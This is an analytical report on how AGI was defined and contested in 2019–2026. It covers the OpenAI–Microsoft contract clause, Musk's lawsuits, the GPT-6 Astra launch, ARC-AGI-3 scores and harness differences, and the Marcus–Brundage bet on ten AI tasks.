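OpenAI's charter definition of AGI is hard to test, but a good deal of money depended on it for almost seven years. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a declaration that OpenAI had built AGI would have stripped Microsoft of valuable rights.

### What OpenAI's board could decide

When Microsoft announced its first big investment in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract stayed secret until it became an exhibit in a 2026 trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically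 valuable work.

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would then lose its commercial rights to the technology, which otherwise lasted through 2030. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft had much more to lose once it was selling products such as its Copilot assistant, which ran on OpenAI's models.

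The arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to set a low bar for AGI and Microsoft a reason to set a high one, and the definition was vague enough to allow either. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, when Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause, OpenAI's executives, including its chief executive Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it.

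Both men may have been sincere, but each man's opinion suited his own company, so outsiders could learn little about AI from either.

### The reported $100 billion threshold

OpenAI capped its investors' returns. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their maximum return and saying "bye". Microsoft would presumably have wanted to make sure it was paid before OpenAI ended the relationship.

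OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim in total. This account comes from documents that The Information obtained and that Maxwell (2024) also describes in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*. The companies have not published the agreement, so the threshold is known only from press reports. However, evidence from the 2026 trial makes a figure of that size plausible. California Insider reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment.

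The threshold makes sense as a commercial term because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. If a competitor sold equally good models for less, OpenAI's profits would fall and OpenAI would be further from AGI by this measure, even though its models were no worse.

The threshold may not even have stood still. From 2025, Microsoft's target return was to rise by 20% a year on top of inflation until OpenAI met it. After four such increases, and ignoring inflation, it would have been

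$92 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $191 billion

If the definition of AGI followed the investors' maximum, as the leaked documents suggest, the profit OpenAI needed to reach AGI roughly doubled over those four years.

A profit threshold has the advantage that accountants can check it. But the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have tried to declare AGI based on a forecast, and the two companies could have argued about the forecast instead.

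### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business and needed Microsoft's consent. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* reports that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not finish by the end of the year. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position, and the agreement the companies announced in October greatly weakened the clause.

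OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so a declaration could no longer cut off its access to the technology.

OpenAI still stood to gain from a declaration of AGI if the panel verified it. The company announced that it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

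Microsoft's interests had become more complicated, though. The agreement allowed it to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. A declaration would apparently have lifted those limits. Because they allowed much more computing power than the systems used to train the leading models of the time had, lifting them probably mattered little in 2025, but it could have mattered more later.

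Having outside experts decide was a sensible way to address the conflict of interest, but the companies did not announce who would choose the experts or which definition the panel would apply. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said only that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. To apply the 2019 definition, the panel would have needed something like a trial across the whole economy, which nobody has run. The reported profit threshold would have required accounting expertise more than AI expertise.

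The verdict could also easily have depended on which experts were chosen. Chen and colleagues would probably have accepted a declaration that Shane Legg would have rejected. They mostly disagree about how much ability AGI requires, and a panel can't resolve that by examining a model more closely.

There is no sign that OpenAI ever made a declaration for the panel to check.

### Dates instead of AGI

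On 27 April 2026, two months after saying that nothing had changed, the companies announced another agreement. The table shows how it differs from their October agreement.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles whether OpenAI has AGI | OpenAI declares it, a panel verifies it | nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models after AGI | through 2032 |
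| Microsoft's exclusive rights | until AGI | ended |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | not announced |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until verified AGI | through 2030, up to a cap |

Microsoft's announcement (2026) never mentions AGI. The closest it comes is stating that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

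Strictly, those words cover only the payments. The new terms deal with the licence and the exclusive rights separately, and neither depends on AGI any more. Access to research methods is less certain, because the announcement doesn't cover it and the full agreement isn't public. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a September briefing that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

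Both companies benefited from giving up the clause. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider, which mattered because Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and a declaration of AGI could no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft early. The companies also no longer had to agree on what AGI was, because their agreement now relied on a fixed date, the end of 2032, instead of a panel's decision.

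### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competing AI company, asked a court to settle the question. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning what he called its founding agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, argued that GPT-4 was already AGI. On his reading, Microsoft's licence covered only what OpenAI made before AGI, so Microsoft had no right to GPT-4.

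Musk's evidence was mainly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning, and 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. He also cited Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. Musk asked for a similar ruling on Q*, a system that OpenAI was reportedly developing, although he conceded in his complaint that it was not clear what Q* was.

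The complaint described AGI as a machine that, like a human, has intelligence for a wide variety of tasks. GPT-4 arguably fit that description, but the 2019 contract set a higher standard. Musk alleged that GPT-4 was superior to people at "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, which falls well short of most economically valuable work. A sommelier's job, for example, includes tasting and serving wine as well as knowing the exam material.

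Musk was more persuasive about incentives. He argued that OpenAI's board would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, because Microsoft had helped restore Altman after the previous board fired him in November 2023, and Altman and Microsoft had then picked most of the new members. Even if he was wrong about the appointments, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so it had reason to put off a declaration it otherwise stood to gain from. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* described OpenAI as needing to be close enough to AGI to justify keeping its research secret, but far enough away to keep delivering profits to Microsoft.

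In August 2024 Musk sued again, in federal court. The new complaint, which legalpdf reproduces in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, added GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to the list of models that he said were AGI. The defendants denied that the models were AGI. OpenAI had good reason to deny it in this lawsuit, even though a finding of AGI would have freed the models from Microsoft's licence.

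Musk also had an interest in whether GPT-4 was AGI. In a 2023 text message, quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have weakened that control and hurt two of his competitors. By March 2026 he seemed to think AGI was still to come, since he posted that Tesla, his car company, would be "one of the companies to make AGI".

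The jury trial began on 27 April 2026, the day the companies announced the end of the clause. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", as The Information reported, and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. She said the issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The jury could consider that without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI. There is no sign that the court ever ruled on whether any model was AGI.

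### Whether AGI became cheaper to claim

Just over four months after the clause ended, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it.

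A formal declaration is certainly less risky for OpenAI than it was. Under the October agreement, OpenAI would have had to put its claim before experts who could reject it. Now it can declare AGI at any time without changing any payment or licence. Informal remarks probably became safer too. Microsoft's researchers had carefully hedged their sentence about GPT-4, but a lawsuit still cited it as evidence that Microsoft had no right to the model. While the clause was in force, an OpenAI executive who spoke loosely about AGI could have given Microsoft's or Musk's lawyers something to quote.

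It is harder to show that the end of the clause caused Brockman's remark. OpenAI had a much stronger model to talk about in September than in April. The Financial Times also linked the launch to a planned stock-market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, which gave OpenAI another reason to impress people. Either the stronger model or the listing could explain the remark without the contract. The clause had never made OpenAI's executives unwilling to think they were close to AGI, and if anything it gave them a financial reason to think so.

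People outside the contract also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, announced in 2023 that it had, and Legg, who works at Google DeepMind, still denied it in 2026. Neither had a licence at stake, which suggests that most of the disagreement about AGI has other causes.

The clause probably affected how OpenAI made its claims more than what its executives believed. A panel would have needed a specific claim about a specific system, which it could have found to be false, whereas nobody can disprove a "spiritual concept". A company about to sell shares has another reason to stay vague, because investors can sue over statements that turn out to be misleading. Saying that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work would still be risky for OpenAI, with or without Microsoft.

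## GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing that day, Greg Brockman suggested that people might decide in a couple of years that AGI arrived around this time, possibly with this model. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

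Neither man named a test that would settle the matter. The evidence most closely tied to the claim was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model.

### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

The AGI Society attributes Brockman's boldest remark, "For me personally, I do think we're there", to his interview with the newsletter Stratechery, but he doesn't say it there. In that interview, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he says that "in some ways" the AGI era has begun. He adds that most people's threshold for AGI probably lies somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one.

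TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes the sentence without saying when or where Brockman said it. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) has a shorter version, "I think we're there", and traces it to a Washington Post report of what he told journalists. Axios also reports from the briefing that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. So he very likely said it at the briefing, where he also left others to decide whether Astra qualified. He was giving a personal opinion, more confident than the one he had given Stratechery.

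Huang said without hedging that AGI had arrived. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", and Huang answered that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. In an earlier post, which he deleted, he had put the number at 300,000, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so Huang was praising a customer that his company partly owned. He didn't define AGI, and Gary Marcus complained about this within hours.

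Sam Altman had dismissed the term AGI two days before the launch, in the Sources podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* quotes him as calling it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He still thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. At a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to invent new things that matter, and called this "very AGI-like", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He and Brockman therefore seem to disagree more about whether declaring AGI means anything than about Astra itself. OpenAI's official account avoided the term and listed benchmark results instead.

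Huang had already made such a declaration on Lex Fridman's podcast, as Tom's Guide reported in *'I think we've achieved AGI'*. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief futurist suggested in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) that society might have entered an AGI era without fully noticing.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does. This is close to Voss's idea of general intelligence but quite far from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. A high score on the benchmark is therefore evidence for AGI in ARC Prize's sense rather than OpenAI's.

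Each game appears as a picture on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player makes a move and sees what changes, but is not told the rules, the controls or even the goal. In one game, code-named tu93, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles, so a player who finished the first level without understanding it will probably get stuck.

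ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games with 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and 55 more for a competition. The official scores come from the semi-private games, so developers can practise the format but not the scored games.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that only five people finished all nine levels of one public game. Some people can solve each game, but most can't solve them all. TechRepublic puts the average human tester's score at 48%, so a score of 100% is well above what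 an ordinary person would get.

The score for a completed level compares the two action counts and squares the result:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions. An AI system that needs 100 actions scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%, and with 10 it would score 100%. Five actions would give 400%, but ARC Prize caps each level at 115%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

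Squaring the ratio penalizes a program that wins by trying everything. But only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience a system needs to learn a game, not how much computation.

### From below 1% to 62.7%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%. Astra reached 62.7% in September with the same basic software around it.

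The scoring also became more lenient. ARC Prize originally used the second-best of ten players as the human baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. It later switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. These changes can account for only a small part of the rise. For the new baseline alone to turn 1% into 62.7%, the median player would have to take about eight times as many actions as the second-best one (√62.7 ≈ 7.9).

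In its better set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this surprised ARC Prize's researchers, who had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to win the games. They now think that a leading model either fails to work out the rules or, once it has, plays about as efficiently as people do.

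In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan to lengthen one coloured mechanism and shorten another. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run its own code. For the maze game, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what had happened.

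This is much better evidence of a world model than that in the *Nature* comment, where Chen and colleagues only required a model to explain what would happen to a rubber bridge. A model's training data might have covered bridges and rubber. Nobody gave the model the rules of these games, and it had to predict correctly to win. The code-writing trial isn't a fair comparison with people, though, because the human players had no computer to program and no scratch pad.

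### One model, two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. Astra reasons at length in private before each move. The Standard harness discards this reasoning after the move and keeps only the notes Astra chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features supplied by the model's developer to preserve the reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and to condense the conversation when it gets too long.

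ARC Prize also tried six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
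| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Keeping the reasoning evidently matters far more than doing a lot of it. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs also used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time, presumably because Astra didn't have to redo reasoning that the Standard harness discards. Oddly, Astra did better with the Standard harness when it did no extra reasoning than when it did a little.

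The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of the six adapter results, but the worst was 96.7%, so reporting the best overstates the model's performance only slightly. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported 98.6% from OpenAI's advance materials. The choice of setting also explains this figure, which matches the run at maximum effort.

A worse problem was that news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played with the Standard harness. The Next Web admits making this mistake in its own launch story, and in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* it says the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness with Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra. In August it ran Sol with the reasoning preserved and said that Sol then did better than Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI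 claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra was a big improvement with either harness, but some of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from changing the harness.

OpenAI changed five other figures in its launch post after publishing it. For instance, it changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are more trustworthy because ARC Prize ran the games itself.

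### Which score counts

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every model the same interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. This view has some merit, since deciding what to write down is part of learning. If companies can bring their own software, it is also hard to tell how much of the work their engineers did. In August, Nvidia built an elaborate system around Claude Opus 5 that completed all 183 public levels, although the model scores only about 30% with the Standard harness.

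The Standard harness, however, puts the model at a disadvantage that human players never had. It wipes the model's memory after every move and leaves it with a page of notes, while people remember what they were thinking. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games. It uses documented features that any developer can call, as The Next Web concedes. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would also test the whole system. Nvidia's result is a weaker warning than it looks, because its engineers worked with public games that they could study, while Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize had not released.

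The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with models that have only played with the Standard harness, but the 99.9% score is more informative about what Astra can do, which is what an AGI claim is about. The dispute also matters less than the gap between the scores suggests, because Astra beats the average person with either harness if 48% is a fair figure for human performance.

Cost is another reason to doubt that Astra learns "as efficiently as a human". The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game if it covered each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, and $5 more if they finished it, so Astra cost roughly twenty times as much. The gap in energy is even larger. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity needed to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra is very inefficient if you count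 money or energy, and more efficient than people if you count moves, so the disagreement is only about what "efficiently" means.

That comparison could change quickly as prices change, though. Claims about the number of moves will hold up longer, and moves are probably the right measure of whether a system can learn where experience is scarce or mistakes have serious consequences.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI

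ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had taken a consistent position when it launched the benchmark, saying that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

Its main reason is that the games are much more orderly than real life. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal to find, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Most jobs are less predictable and have no defined endpoint. A manager may have to decide what a project should achieve, and a nurse's patient may react in an unexpected way. The definition covers *any* skill a person can acquire, and 55 grid games are a small and rather uniform sample of those skills.

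Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, makes a similar point in Information Age. He thinks the benchmark measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to something new, and has offered to eat his hat if nobody can find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Others can check this prediction, although Walsh didn't say which things he had in mind.

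A benchmark of this kind is also limited in what it can show. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current AI can't, and designs new ones when AI catches up. Failing such a test reveals a real gap between people and machines, but passing it shows only that this gap has closed, and there may be others that nobody has thought to test. On this approach, AGI has arrived when people run out of such tasks, and they could only be sure of that some time afterwards. This may fit Brockman's view, since he also spoke about how the moment would look in retrospect.

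Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, goes further, arguing that no benchmark can settle the question while the definition is so unstable. She points out that OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and asks which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools. These are reasonable questions, but they weaken confident denials of AGI as much as confident claims of it.

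Evidence about paid work is more directly relevant to OpenAI's charter definition, and Astra's record on it was mixed. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced. Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work projects but lost about as many on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. A model rated 80 Elo points below another loses about 61% of direct comparisons with it.

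So Astra had become much better than its predecessor at learning unfamiliar games but somewhat worse at one sample of economically useful tasks. People who shared Voss's idea of AGI and people who shared Gubrud's would have drawn opposite conclusions from the launch.

### Near-perfect scores from three companies

Other models caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores on ARC-AGI-3:

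| Date (2026) | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | GPT-6 | OpenAI | 99.95% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100.00% |

ARC Prize doesn't say which harness produced each of these scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses. But GPT-6's 99.95% is close to Astra's adapter result and far from 62.7%, so the later models probably used a Provider Adapter too. If they did, their scores should be compared with Astra's 99.9%, and the difference between 62.7% and 100% doesn't measure two months of progress.

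The benchmark no longer separates the best models from each other, but it still separates them from many cheaper ones. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, though both had done fairly well on the previous benchmark in the series, which used puzzles that require no exploration. The harness could also account for some of that gap.

Scores rose from below 1% to 100% in eight months, which raises the suspicion that developers trained their models for this kind of game. They could have done so, because the public games were open to everyone and people had submitted nearly a million sets of results on them. A model trained on the format would still have to discover the rules of an unpublished game by playing it, but the game would be more familiar to the model than to a person new to the format.

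If an ARC-AGI-3 score is proof of AGI, at least three companies have now built it, and Astra was the first. That would fit Brockman's remark to reporters that AGI had come gradually and not in the one big moment he once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

### Astra against the older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It did so because, in its words, "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and neither Brockman nor Huang had suggested one.

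Several older proposed tests would be much harder to stage than a grid game. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to take a university degree alongside human students. AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wanted to see whether machines could do the jobs people do for a living. In the Piaget–MacGyver Room, a machine faces whatever problems the testers can construct from the objects in a room.

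The society's only evidence on the Turing test came from earlier GPT models. GPT-5 passed in San Diego with a good persona prompt, so Astra quite possibly would too, but this is a guess. The society also relied on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, though passing it would tell us little about Astra, since nearly any language model arguably could.

Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities in the comparison. Whether that matters depends partly on how AGI is defined. A language model can't make coffee without a robot, and DeepMind's scale, for one, treats physical tasks as optional. Nilsson's test is harder to set aside because it is close to what OpenAI's own charter requires.

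The society also warned against giving one model credit for what another has done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer could check. Only that translation is evidence of what Astra can do. Metaculus applies the same rule in its AGI questions.

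## What current systems still lack: the Marcus–Brundage tasks and learning from experience

The AGI Society's comparison also included ten tasks from a wager between the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and said it would be great to see whether it could make progress on any of the ten. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at even one. He raised the list again three days later in a response to Jensen Huang. Forrester quotes him as accusing Huang of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

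### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage set out the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet only makes sense for Brundage if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000). Early in 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

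A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the outcome, and may take months to do so. The judges are supposed to consider whether a task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company has tried it. Brundage can't win with ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring to each task is allowed. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

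| Task | Whose ability it should match | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | ordinary adults | no public test |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | ordinary adults | no public test, probably feasible |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries with nothing made up | ordinary adults | open |
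| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | ordinary adults | done by Astra for simple grid games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | experts | no public test, probably feasible |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | experts | open |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | the very best people | open |
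| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | the very best people | open |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | the very best people | arguable, because of this year's proofs |
| Turn proofs from mathematical papers into a form that a computer can check | the very best people | done for some hard proofs, full test not run |

AI is closest to finishing the last task, translating mathematical proofs into checkable form. According to the AGI Society, Astra has already done this for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The original task allowed arbitrary proofs, but Marcus and Brundage softened it after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. A system now has to correctly translate all of 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that a little extra reading can connect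 to them. A system that translates each proof correctly 95% of the time would still fail the test about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 covers much of the video-game task, because the games were new to it. But those games pause until the player moves, while a racing game keeps running. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per computer task in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, about half as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, but these times don't show whether Astra could react fast enough to steer in a racing game.

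For the film and the novel, the main difficulty is setting up a fair test. The work has to be newer than the model's training data, and the judges have to keep reviews away from the model. They could check how well it recognises humour by comparing the moments it labels funny with those when a cinema audience laughs. Legal briefs also look feasible, since ordinary software can check every citation against a database, though lawyers would still have to judge the quality of the argument.

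Marcus and Brundage listed obituaries among the tasks for ordinary adults, then clarified that they meant obituaries of the length and quality found in the *New York Times*, which few ordinary adults could write. If an obituary contains 50 facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, only about 60% of its obituaries will be free of errors. The newspaper also prints corrections, so the judges will need to decide whether to require perfection or the error rate of a good journalist. The same question applies to the coding task, because very few programmers write 10,000 lines without a bug.

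Even if AI does all six tasks for ordinary adults and experts, plus the proof task, Brundage has only seven. To win, he also needs a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. His best hope is that this year's mathematical proofs count as the discovery, if the judges accept mathematics as science and don't mind that people posed the problems.

So Marcus could win the bet even if AI had matched every ordinary adult and most experts. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and is right about their difficulty, since hardly anyone can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester also complains that Marcus moved on to these tasks after helping to write the ten-part definition of AGI. That is unfair, because Marcus and Brundage published the list almost a year before the definition appeared.

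The case that AGI has not arrived is much stronger when it is based on what ordinary employees can do. A new office worker makes mistakes, learns from them, and after six months no longer needs the instructions. Their manager can leave them alone with a week's work and expect either the result or a request for help. If the printer jams, they can walk over and fix it. Current models know far more than the new worker on the first day, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that they have no persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set the problem, check the answer and correct it.

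### Changing the weights or keeping a notebook

Training changes a model's parameters, or weights, and the changes can affect its behavior in situations quite unlike the training examples. Companies normally freeze the weights when they release a model. After that, the model can carry what it learns from one session to the next only through notes that the harness saves.

Companies have good reasons to freeze the weights. The same weights support many skills, so training on new material can damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A company also serves the same model to millions of people. If it kept training the model on their conversations, one customer's secrets might turn up in another's chat, and a malicious user could train it to behave badly. A separate copy for each customer would be safer but far more expensive. Notes cost much less, and people can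 read and correct them.

But a note contains only what the model managed to put into words, and it helps only if the model finds it at the right moment. A learner driver can write down everything the instructor says and still need practice. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra's learning didn't last. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) points out that Astra threw away the shorthand it had invented for each game and couldn't build on it in other tasks.

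In a Stratechery interview in September, Ben Thompson told Greg Brockman that he thinks agents became so useful because they can write things down. He asked whether that was enough or whether AGI needs a model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that it is a detail whether memory sits in the weights, in a scratchpad or somewhere else. He cares more about whether the system can learn from you and adapt to what you need. He added that two years earlier people would have said models needed to take in enormously long texts, but a scratchpad with shorter ones turned out to go "unreasonably far".

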